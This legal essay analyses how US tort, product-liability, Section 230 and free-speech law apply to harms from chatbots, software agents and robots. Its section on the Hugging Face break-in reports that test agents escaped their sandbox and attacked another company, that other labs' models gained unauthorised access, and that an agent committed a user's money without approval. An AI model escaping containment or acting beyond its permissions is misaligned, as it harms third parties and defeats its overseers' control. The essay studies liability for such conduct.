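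Conway left the question open, so the defence is still available to other companies. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), by the free-speech group FIRE, argues that she overlooked the expressive decisions developers make whenever they train and adjust a model. There is also a tension in her reasoning, because if users have a right to receive the words, it is not obvious why that right should depend on whether a human chose them. For example, a law that forbade chatbots to criticise the governor would restrict what citizens can read, however the model produced the criticism. Higher courts will probably give chatbot output at least some protection.

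A First Amendment defense would not end most of these lawsuits. The lack of an age check is not a message, and a court that limits product liability to design has already excluded much of what the First Amendment would protect. The cases are harder when families object to the conversation itself. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told reporters that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. Philosophy books use those words too, and American courts would not hold a publisher strictly liable for a reader's despair. But unlike a book, a chatbot can keep replying to someone who is getting worse, and the families' best design claims concern what the system does at that point.

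### Section 230

Section 230 protects online companies from liability for the comments, advertisements, pictures and videos that their users post, as Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) explains. Claimants in the social media cases therefore say they are suing over the platforms' features rather than users' posts. In February 2026, a state judge in San Jose tentatively accepted that argument in California's suit against TikTok.

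Meta tried to appeal immediately against federal rulings that denied it section 230 protection on some claims. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) that it did not yet have jurisdiction to hear those appeals. The decision binds federal trial courts in California and other western states, but only on the timing of appeals. The court did not decide whether section 230 covers the features. A company that loses the section 230 argument early will normally have to hand over its documents, and perhaps go through a trial, before an appeals court considers the argument.

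Chatbot companies have a weaker claim to section 230 because the model composes its own answers. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes *Bouck*, in which a judge deciding a motion to dismiss ruled that a platform's generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Conway's order in *Garcia* does not discuss section 230. The argument that other people wrote the model's training text seems weak, because a journalist also learns from other people's writing and is still the author of her articles. The section 230 defence seems stronger where a chatbot has simply copied someone else's web page.

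### Why a robot's maker can rarely use these defences

Social media companies can raise both Section 230 and the First Amendment as defences, chatbot companies mainly the First Amendment, and robot makers usually neither. When the care-home robot knocked the visitor over, it wasn't communicating anything to her or following an instruction posted by a member of the public, so its builder would need a different defence.

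The pill dispenser's model makes its mistake in a line of text, something like "one tablet daily", which is also what the chatbot told its user. In the dispenser, nobody reads that text, and a motor acts on it by dropping a tablet into a cup. Because this last step is physical, the man's lawyers can describe the whole accident as a mechanical one.

Some robot cases will still raise section 230 or free-speech questions. Suppose a household robot follows a recipe that a stranger posted online and sets fire to the kitchen. Its maker might argue that section 230 protects it because the recipe came from someone else. The owner would answer that her claim is about the robot leaving a pan on the heat and doesn't treat the maker as a publisher. A humanoid robot that persuaded its owner to take the wrong dose of a medicine would, like the talking teddy bear, raise the same free-speech questions as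 a chatbot.

### When a person acts on the words

Because a chatbot cannot physically touch anyone, its words usually cause physical injury only when somebody acts on them, and the company will argue that this person caused the injury.

The argument is strongest in cases of suicide. In Florida, a defendant is not liable for another person's suicide unless it owed that person a legal duty. Custody can create that duty, as when a hospital has custody of a patient. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies had no physical custody of her son but argued that its control over the app should count instead. Conway noted that she had cited no authority for this. Conway instead found a duty under a 1992 decision of the Supreme Court of Florida, which requires anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others to take precautions if they are in a position to control the risk. Garcia's allegation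 that the defendants knew the dangers when they released the app was enough to let the negligence claim continue.

A finding of duty does not settle causation, so a jury would still have had to decide what role the app played in Sewell's death. The K.G.M. verdict suggests that jurors will sometimes blame software for harm that developed through years of voluntary use. They may be more willing to do so when the user is a child, because the law does not expect a 14-year-old to show an adult's judgment.

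Foreseeability can also be easier to prove against a chatbot company than against the video game publishers in the older cases, because a chatbot user may describe his state of mind in detail, while a publisher learns nothing about a player's. If a user types that he is planning to hurt himself and the system carries on as before, the company will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, since the chat logs record what he typed. The same logs could clear the company if the user gave no sign of what he intended.

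OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Claimants face this problem even when the AI has a body. George McGee was pressing the accelerator when his Tesla hit the Tahoe, and the man with the pill dispenser swallows each tablet himself. But McGee was careless, whereas the gunman in Florida and Soelberg in Connecticut killed people deliberately. Courts are much more willing to treat a deliberate crime than carelessness as the sole legal cause of a death. They make exceptions when the defendant should have guarded against that particular crime. For example, the Missouri appeals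 court let Andrew Ameer's mother sue Lyft even though a carjacker had shot him.

A person attacked by a chatbot user resembles Benavides and Angulo, the bystanders in Key Largo, in that nobody can accuse the victim of misusing the product. This helps Suzanne Adams's estate but not her son's, although his estate does not have to explain why OpenAI should be liable for a murder. Seeborg gave a related reason for letting *Lyons* proceed separately. A company's duty to warn depends on which risks it knew about, and OpenAI may have known more about the danger to users than about the danger to people around them, or the reverse. The two cases could therefore end differently, although they concern the same man and the same conversations.

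## What law applies when a software agent damages computers, data or money?

The chatbot lawsuits mostly concern deaths and injuries, but people harmed by software agents have more often lost files, working time or money. American tort law protects these less than it protects bodies and physical property. The main obstacle is the economic loss rule, which usually bars tort claims by people who have lost only money.

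### Why tort law leaves most financial loss to contract

Justice Traynor gave one reason for the rule in *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965). Seely had bought a truck for his haulage business, and it bounced so violently that he couldn't use it normally. Traynor's court in California had adopted strict liability two years earlier, but he declined to apply it to a truck that merely performed badly. He thought a buyer could fairly bear the risk that a product would fail to meet his business needs, unless the maker had promised otherwise, but not the risk that it would injure him. Seely still won because the maker had given him a warranty.

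When the parties are strangers, courts worry that claims for purely financial loss would never end. Gas leaked for months from a storage site at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, and thousands of residents moved out temporarily, so local businesses lost customers. The Supreme Court of California held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover purely financial losses in negligence. If the court had compensated a dry cleaner, it would have found it hard to reject claims from the dry cleaner's suppliers.

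Neither reason applies to a stranger whose files an agent has deleted. He had no chance to bargain with the agent's developer, and he is an obvious victim rather than a distant one. His customers, who can't use his website that day, are more like the businesses near the gas leak. Whether he can recover damages depends largely on whether his files count as property.

### A smashed server and a wiped one

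Suppose a small company stores drawings for architects. A defective robot rolls into its server, which costs $200,000 to replace, and the company loses $30,000 of business in the meantime. The robot's maker is strictly liable for the whole $230,000, because the lost business resulted from property damage.

Suppose instead somebody else's software agent deletes the drawings. Recreating them costs $200,000, and the company again loses $30,000 of business, but the server is undamaged. The company can claim the same $230,000 if the drawings count as property and the agent counts as a product, but if the drawings are not property, it may have no product liability claim for either loss.

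American courts have not settled whether harm to data or software counts as physical damage, and many of the decisions come from insurance disputes, where the wording of the policy matters. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal judge in Arizona found "physical damage" after a power cut wiped programming from a company's computers. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit took a narrower view, reasoning that a computer with faulty software is like a lock whose owner has forgotten the combination, because both are useless but undamaged.

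That comparison suits a machine that someone can reset, but it fits the drawings poorly because they cannot be recovered. New York's highest court also held in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007) that a person can sue for conversion, the civil counterpart of theft, over electronic records as well as paper ones. A court that protects files from theft has little reason not to protect them from destruction. Still, section 402A requires "physical harm" to property, and a cautious judge could rule that deleting files does not meet that requirement.

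Downtime and clean-up costs are harder to recover without property damage. If the company restores the drawings from a backup in one afternoon, it has lost some trade and paid a technician, but it still has everything it owned. If an intruder only copies the drawings, the company still has them but may spend a great deal on investigating.

These cases depend on whether property is physically damaged, not on whether the system has a body. The company would have lost only trade if the robot had unplugged the server, but it would have had ruined hardware to claim for if the agent had switched off the cooling and the server had overheated. Still, the rule will usually favour the victims of robots, because robots are much more likely than software agents to break things.

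### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers, because it wanted an accurate measurement. It also tried to isolate the test from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently in search of material about the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company.

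Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets. Cameron's *The five-day gap* describes how Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. Its loss therefore seems to have been mostly clean-up costs, which are hard to recover under the economic loss rule. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but that Hugging Face would not sue for now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

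A strict product liability claim would face a more basic problem because OpenAI had not sold the agents to anyone. Even a company that leases its goods hands them to someone else, whereas OpenAI was using the agents itself. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released, but OpenAI did not offer customers the version without filters. In *Rodgers*, the lack of commercial distribution was enough to defeat a claim over the risk-scoring formula.

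This limit applies to machines too. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe was a test vehicle. If her family had gone to court, Uber could have argued that it had never put its driving system on the market, and the family would probably have had to prove negligence.

### Why California pleaded nuisance and unfair competition

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

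California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that anyone believed a statement or lost money. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure conditions and watched them constantly. This claim concerns what the company said, so it doesn't depend on whether the agents were products.

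The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, so the total will depend on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting each misleading communication could produce a far larger penalty. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this statute and a related one on false advertising. Implants are tangible products, so the state does not use the statute only to avoid having to prove that something is a product.

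A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road or a river. In California, it must affect a community or a considerable number of people. Some states have used the doctrine against manufacturers, with mixed results. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld an order requiring former sellers of lead paint to pay to clean up older homes, while in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to the sale of opioids.

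The Oklahoma decision doesn't help OpenAI much. That court was troubled by holding a company responsible for a lawful product it had sold and no longer controlled. OpenAI was running these agents itself, which makes it more like a factory leaking fumes. OpenAI's better argument is that a break-in at one business does not interfere with a public right. California anticipates this by describing other incidents and alleging a continuing threat to any computer connected to the internet. The court may have to decide whether the risk of future attacks is enough.

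These two claims suit a state better than product liability would. California does not have to show that it was injured or that OpenAI sold anything, and it can ask for orders about how the company tests its models. The state's specialised AI law was of little use here because, KQED reports, it requires companies to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Florida's June suit, by contrast, concerns ChatGPT, which anybody can use. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit also includes strict liability and negligence claims.

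Bonta compared the agents to products when he announced the suit. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes him as saying that for a car or a toy alike, the law is "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". That is a fair summary of negligence, but California did not plead negligence, and the relief it seeks would not compensate Hugging Face.

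OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The point about other labs has some factual support, since Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during evaluations (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*).

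As a legal defence, however, it could backfire, because if every lab knows about the problem, a lab can hardly call the next escape unforeseeable. A company also can't excuse its carelessness by showing that its competitors are equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most other tugs had none either.

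### What a private victim could plead

Negligence is the most natural claim for a stranger, because it requires neither a product nor a sale. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that legal experts expect most civil suits to rely on negligence, and that further incidents would make it easier to argue that an AI lab should have foreseen the harm. In California, a recent statute, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI acted on its own.

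Lawfare observed that OpenAI's disclosure did not describe the failure as negligence. A claimant would have a stronger case arguing that OpenAI turned off the filters without making sure its other safeguards would work than objecting only that the filters were off. The narrower objection would probably not succeed, since a company has to measure dangerous abilities somehow.

The economic loss rule still applies to negligence claims, but some courts have allowed victims of computer intrusions to sue. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court let hospital employees sue their employer after criminals stole their personal data and used it to file false tax returns. The court held that a claimant can recover purely financial loss if the defendant breached a duty that does not come from a contract. Writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan proposes a broader rule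 for cases where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Courts would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional injury, and the claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Under that proposal, Hugging Face would have a good claim for its clean-up costs.

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. The law already imposes strict liability for some activities, such as blasting with dynamite, for this reason. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes the same treatment for advanced AI. Under the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use.

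Testing unfiltered hacking agents fits the second condition, because few companies do it. The first is harder to meet because "physical harm" means harm to people or tangible property, so the claimant would again have to argue that data qualifies. A claimant can plead both this theory and negligence, but evidence for one will tend to weaken the other. If better isolation would have contained the agents, as California's complaint implies, then reasonable care might have made the test safe enough.

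A trespass claim seems plausible because the agents entered somebody else's computers. Under *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), such a claim in California requires damage to the computer system or impairment of how it works. Intel lost because a former employee's mass emails had only annoyed its staff. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, so it could probably meet this requirement. It would have more trouble proving intent, because trespass to someone's possessions is a deliberate wrong.

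The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act raises the same problem of intent. It is mainly a criminal statute, but it lets some victims sue, and it counts the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring data as a loss. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the reported conduct would probably fall within the act if a human had done it, but no individual directed these agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI did tell them to break into computers, but only as part of its own test. The act rules out claims for negligent software design, so a victim can't avoid the intent requirement by arguing that OpenAI built its agents carelessly.

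### Customers and liability caps

If a company hires a software agent that deletes its files, it can recover financial loss under its contract with the provider, without relying on tort law. But business software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap the provider's liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. If the company with the architects' drawings had paid $100 a month for the agent, it could recover at most $1,200 of its $230,000 loss.

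Courts usually enforce such caps between businesses. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every state, limiting consequential damages is presumed unconscionable when consumer goods injure someone, but not when the loss is commercial. A consumer whose household robot breaks her wrist can therefore overcome a cap that would bind a company whose software agent wiped its accounts. Even in commercial cases, not every cap is enforceable. California courts, for example, will not enforce a cap on damages for deliberate wrongdoing.

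Customers with large losses therefore look for a tort claim that the cap doesn't cover. Delta Air Lines says it lost more than $500 million when CrowdStrike's faulty update grounded thousands of its flights in 2024. A Georgia judge ruled in May 2025 that Delta could pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that any damages would be in the single-digit millions. The ruling came before trial and does not bind other courts, but it suggests how much money can depend on whether a claim falls under contract or tort law.

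Hugging Face had no contract for the agents that attacked it, so a liability cap in a customer's contract would not limit its claim. A victim without a contract can therefore have a harder case to prove than a customer would, but recover much more if it wins.

### Who planned the harmful step?

Many disputes over agents will involve a user who gave an instruction and a developer whose agent carried it out badly. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes dividing responsibility according to how the human and the agent shared the planning. The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's analysis of acting together as having plans that fit together. Yao claims only that users behave as though the agent shares a plan with them, not that it really does.

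One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao proposes that a court read the agent's logs and ask whether the harmful step was a means to what the user wanted, whether the user had authorised it, and whether the agent should have asked first.

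The sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's goal, but he never approved it. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and is usually not responsible for the contractor's methods. The developer, or the company that deployed the agent, may therefore be liable for letting it make a large financial commitment without confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly let the agent spend his money without his approval, he would bear some of the blame. When a person only follows an AI's advice, such as a lawyer relying on its legal research, the outcome depends on whether the system made its uncertainty clear and whether the person checked the advice.

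In other cases, an agent abandons the user's goal. Yao compares this to an employee who goes off on a "frolic", for which the employer is not liable. Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. He would also require developers to keep reliable logs and allow courts to hold missing records against them.

This is a sensible way to divide blame between a user and a developer, and it works the same way for a robot that follows instructions. It is less helpful for deciding whether anyone can recover damages. Heyneman lost only money, so a strict liability claim would face the economic loss rule, and the developer's terms might cap any contract claim. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions. The framework also adds little to the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI both built the agents and set their task.

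### If a robot had escaped instead

Suppose a company is testing a walking robot, and the robot gets out of the laboratory, walks into a workshop next door and wrecks a $200,000 machine. The workshop's owner could not bring a strict product liability claim against the company, because the company hadn't sold the robot. She also has no contract with the company, and the computer-access statute would not apply.

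But she would have a straightforward negligence claim. The broken machine is property, so she could recover its value and the business she lost while it was out of action. She would only have to show that the company had been careless, for instance by leaving a door unlocked. Trespass would be difficult to prove because the company did not mean the robot to leave. A claim that the test was abnormally dangerous would easily meet the "physical harm" requirement, but it would probably fail if a locked door could have prevented the accident.

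California could also sue the robotics company for unfair competition if the company had misled the public about its safety precautions. Public nuisance would be harder to prove if the robot had threatened only one building. A robot can do damage only where it can walk, but agents that reach the internet can attack computers anywhere, and hundreds of them can do so at once.

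## Is a defect harder to prove in a software agent than in a robot?

Even if the robot that wrecked the workshop and the agent that deleted the architects' drawings had both been on sale, and a court treated both as products, their victims would still have to prove a defect. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, writes in an abstract on LexBlog that many tort scholars think AI is too opaque for victims to do this in ordinary cases. One proposal is to hold AI companies liable without proof of a defect, but Geistfeld opposes this because of how it could affect the cost of insurance.

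*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) describes a neural network as a black box filled with billions or trillions of inscrutable numbers. A computer sets these numbers, called weights, by adjusting them repeatedly during training, so no engineer chooses them. This makes a robot's neural network as hard to read as a chatbot's. If a defect is easier to prove in a robot, the reason must lie outside the network, most obviously in the motors, sensors and brakes, which an engineer can take apart.

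### Manufacturing defects and identical copies

A robot's physical parts give its victim an extra claim, for a manufacturing defect. If a distance sensor left the factory with a cracked lens, the robot departs from its maker's design, and an expert can show the jury the bad sensor next to a good one.

A hosted agent rarely departs from its design. A corrupted file or badly configured server could make one customer's agent behave differently from the rest, but all customers normally get the same weights. A model that answers the same question differently on different days hasn't necessarily departed from its design either, because developers usually build in some randomness.

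Identical copies can still have a manufacturing defect, though. If a bottler buys a bad batch of glass, every bottle in the run may be weak, and all of them are defective because they don't meet the bottler's specification. Such a defect is hard to prove in a model because nobody specified in advance what its weights should be. The developer wrote the training program and chose the data, and training produced the weights.

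Herbosch suggests that a court could get round this by defining the product narrowly, as the finished weights and the operations they perform, rather than broadly, to include the training process. Training data would then resemble a material used up in manufacturing, and flawed data could be a manufacturing defect rather than a design flaw. Suppose a developer told its contractors to label methotrexate as a weekly drug, and one of them labelled thousands of prescriptions "daily". Those labels departed from the developer's intentions much as the weak glass departed from the bottler's. The man who took the tablets wouldn't need to propose a safer design, and the developer couldn't avoid liability by showing that it had checked the data carefully.

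No established case law supports the theory. It would also help only a claimant who could find the bad labels and connect them to the mistake. Developers train general chatbots on so much text that this may be impossible. Someone harmed by a robot might have a better chance if the maker had trained it on a modest set of recordings from its own cameras.

### Inferring a defect from the accident

Under the malfunction doctrine in section 3 of the Third Restatement, a jury may infer a defect from the accident itself, without proof of a specific flaw. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a defect, and the evidence must let the jury conclude that other causes were not solely responsible.

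The doctrine responds to a problem that Justice Traynor described in 1944. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, he wrote that manufacturing processes were usually inaccessible or "beyond the ken of the general public". The maker of a neural network does not fully understand it either, but can at least test it.

Courts have already applied this reasoning to software inside machines. In 2013 a federal judge in California allowed a claim over Ida St. John's 2005 Toyota Camry to proceed, although the plaintiff's experts could not identify the exact software fault they blamed for the car's acceleration. But Roland Mracek's case over the da Vinci surgical robot showed that a breakdown alone may not be enough to prove a defect.

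A care-home robot that knocks someone over in an empty, well-lit corridor fits the doctrine well. An agent that deletes a folder nobody mentioned fits it fairly well too, but the jury would have to consider whether the customer gave a careless instruction, granted the agent too much access, or let it read a web page where an attacker had planted commands. A chatbot's wrong answer fits badly because even the best chatbots give wrong answers, so a single one is weak evidence of a defect.

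Geistfeld thinks the Third Restatement put the malfunction doctrine on the wrong foundation for AI. He leads the drafting of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, and he summarised his argument in The ALI Adviser in July 2026. The Restatement treats a malfunction as a departure from the maker's manifest intent, meaning the intent evident in the design. This works for an airbag, which is designed to inflate in response to specific physical triggers. If the airbag meets those specifications and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned.

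AI developers tend to specify the outcome instead, with goals such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash or harmful answer then departs from the developer's intent, so the developer would be strictly liable each time, however good the system was. It would have faced less legal risk without the goal. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. He would return to section 402A, which in his reading rests on a kind of warranty against malfunctions that frustrate consumers' expectations. The jury would decide whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers expect. Adequately warned consumers don't expect a safeguard to catch everything, so one failure would not prove a malfunction.

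His objection to the current definition is good, but courts could address it more simply. A developer that trains a car not to crash is aiming for a very low crash rate rather than zero crashes, and a court could treat that rate as the intended design. His own test has a different weakness, which is that it relies on warnings. A developer could put a warning about possible mistakes under every answer and argue that nobody was entitled to expect better.

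The perfection tax would apply to both cars and chatbots. The proposed remedy would probably help chatbot companies more, because they can show every user a warning, while a robot's maker cannot warn everyone the robot might hit.

### What people expect of a car and of a chatbot

Some states still use the consumer expectations test for design defects. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the Supreme Court of California limited the test to cases in which ordinary users know from experience how safe a product should be. Drivers know that a car shouldn't explode while idling at a traffic light, but not how its frame should behave in a particular collision, so a claimant who alleges that the frame's design was defective has to use the risk-benefit test.

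A driverless car that hits someone on a pedestrian crossing in broad daylight is much like the exploding car. Whether a driverless car should have predicted that a cyclist would swerve around a pothole is more like the question about the frame.

Chatbots are newer, and people know that they make things up. Herbosch finds it hard to say what a consumer may reasonably expect of a system that is bound to be imperfect, and notes that developers can shape those expectations through the information they give. The man with the methotrexate would face the argument that an ordinary user would have checked the answer against the label. Expectations about how a system should behave may be firmer than expectations about its accuracy. A customer who asks an agent to tidy up a server doesn't expect it to erase the drawings without asking. Hardly anyone expects a study aid to give a teenager instructions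 for suicide, which helps to explain why the Raine family chose the consumer expectations test.

A robot's warning can be specific, such as an instruction to stay behind a yellow line while the arm is moving. "This chatbot can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so a patient learns very little from it about the answer on his screen. If he complained of a missing warning, his best evidence would be test results showing that the developer knew its model confused "weekly" with "daily", because a company can warn specifically about a risk it knows of. Adding more warnings can make people stop noticing them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Under the Third Restatement, a warning does not excuse a company from adopting a reasonable safer design.

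### A safer design for a neural network

A reasonable alternative design is hard to describe for a neural network, because nobody can point to one weight and say what it should have been. Herbosch lists more realistic proposals, such as different training data, a different technique, or an interface that makes human supervision easier. A product without AI could also qualify, but probably not if it lacked the advantages that made people want the AI. For example, consulting a pharmacist may not qualify as an alternative to a free chatbot that answers questions in the middle of the night.

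The easiest alternative designs to prove are those outside the network, such as the bumper switch that the care-home robot lacked. An agent's developer could require a person's approval before any deletion, or keep deleted files for 30 days. An expert could build any of these and demonstrate it in court.

In this respect, a software agent is closer to a robot than to a chatbot. Agents and robots both act through a limited set of commands, which an ordinary program can block. A chatbot acts through sentences, and to block a dangerous one, a filter has to interpret it, usually with another model that makes its own mistakes.

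It is harder to prove that a change to the network itself would have been a better design. Training a model to be more careful about doses may make it worse at something else, and the claimant's expert can seldom afford to retrain it to find out. In a crash case, the victim would have to show that the developer could reasonably have anticipated and tested for that kind of crash, and there may be far too many kinds to test. Even if the claimant proves a better design, the Third Restatement also requires the jury to find that the product was "not reasonably safe" without it.

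The developer's next version can be very good evidence. If the June model misreads "weekly" and the July model doesn't, the improvement was evidently possible by July. The federal rules of evidence bar a claimant from using a safety improvement that the maker adopted after the injury to prove a defect, but allow its use to show that the improvement was feasible if the maker denies it. The rule does not cover improvements made before the injury, and California does not apply its own version of this rule in strict liability cases. A hosted model may change several times a year, so the date of each version could affect which improvements the jury hears about.

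### A force limiter and a dose check

Herbosch notes that the risk-benefit test resembles Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of an injury (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < P × L. The figures in the two examples below are invented.

A company has sold 10,000 kitchen robots without a force limiter, a device that stops the arm when it presses too hard. Each limiter would have cost $150 and slowed the robot slightly, costing its owner another $50 over the robot's life, for a total of $2 million across all the robots. Without limiters, the robots will crush 40 hands, at an average loss of $90,000. Limiters would prevent 30 of those injuries and save $2.7 million, which is more than they cost, so the design looks defective. It would still look defective if limiters prevented only 23 injuries,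 saving $2.07 million.

A hypothetical chatbot answers 20 million questions a year about drug doses. One answer in a million leads to a serious injury, which makes 20 injuries a year at an average loss of $100,000. A dose check would cost $500,000 a year to run and prevent 16 of the injuries, saving $1.6 million. It would also block 1 per cent of the correct answers, or about 200,000 a year. If each blocked answer costs someone $2 in time and trouble, the check costs $900,000 in total, and leaving it out looks like a defect. If each costs $10, the total is $2.5 million, and leaving it out looks sensible. The check breaks even at $5.50 per blocked answer, and it is not obvious how anyone would prove that the true figure is $4 rather than $7.

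| What the jury needs | Force limiter | Dose check |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the safeguard | Supplier's price list | Developer's computing bills |
| Injuries without it | Accident reports and hospital records | Mostly unknown, because few users report back |
| Share it would prevent | Bench tests with a force gauge | Tests on old chats, although users may rephrase a blocked question |
| Usefulness lost | Timed tasks in a kitchen | The value of answers that nobody received |

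The lost usefulness is the hardest figure to obtain, and it may include injuries. Some of the 200,000 people will lose ten minutes phoning a pharmacist, and others will guess the dose. If 20 of the 200,000 guess badly enough to end up in hospital each year, the dose check causes more injuries than the 16 it prevents. The chatbot's logs would record the blocked answers but not the guesses.

The figures for an agent's approval step are easier to find. Its developer can measure how many approvals the agent would request and how long people take to give them. The architects' drawings have a replacement cost. The main unknown is how many customers would click "yes" without reading.

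### Comparison with a careful human

Jurors can avoid some of this calculation if they can compare the machine with a human. Herbosch accepts a comparison with the risks of doing the same activity without AI as one possible benchmark, though not the only one. Some of the scholars he cites think the test should not compare AI with human behaviour.

The comparison with a human is easiest for driving. People drive on the same roads, insurers and police have counted their crashes for decades, and most jurors have a good idea of what an attentive driver would have seen. The comparison can hurt either side. A maker can show that its cars crash less often than people do. But a car with a low crash rate may still hit a pedestrian whom any attentive driver would have avoided, and the low rate does not show that the car's design was reasonable in that situation.

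For conversation, it isn't clear which human to compare the software with. A pharmacist would have seen the man's prescription, a friend would probably have told him to read the label, and a stranger on an internet forum might have given him any advice, good or bad. A comparison with friends would also lack data, because nobody collects statistics on injuries caused by their medical advice.

Software agents often do work that people also do. A systems administrator who wasn't sure whether anyone needed a folder would ask before deleting it, and a juror who has worked in an office doesn't need an expert to explain that.

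### Sensor logs, chat logs and old versions

A robot's log may contain camera images, distance readings and motor commands, but only what its sensors picked up and its maker chose to keep. In *Benavides*, the claimants needed an outside researcher to recover data from the car. A robot accident also leaves evidence that the maker doesn't control, such as dents, witnesses and security footage.

A chat log contains every word the user and the system exchanged, and the user can often save a copy. An agent's log can list every command it sent, and the computer that received the commands may have its own record. A person harmed by software may therefore have better evidence of what the system did than a person hit by a robot. But a chat log doesn't record anything that happened away from the screen, such as whether a user looked at the label before swallowing a tablet.

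Logs are useful only if they are kept. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices. Someone suing over an injury would usually need far fewer conversations, often mainly their own.

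The exact version of the system matters as much as the log. A robot in a lawyer's storeroom stays as it was on the day of the accident, as long as nobody connects it to the internet. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and the developer may have retired it by the time anyone sues. Even with the right version, asking the question again may produce the correct dose, because the model's answers vary. An expert would have to ask thousands of times, using the original settings and any hidden instructions, and report the error rate. That rate would be better evidence of a design defect than a single transcript, but the expert can't measure it without the developer's cooperation or a court order.

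Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using an AI system's observable behaviour as evidence of what the people behind it did wrong. Its pursuit of goals would be evidence of their intent, its predictions would be evidence of their foresight, and its safety features would be evidence of the care they took. The safety features are the most useful evidence in a product case, because a missing approval step is something a developer decided to leave out. Inferring intent from the system's goals is riskier, because a system can pursue a goal in ways its developer did not want. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were plainly pursuing a goal, but that does not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in.

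### Whom jurors blame

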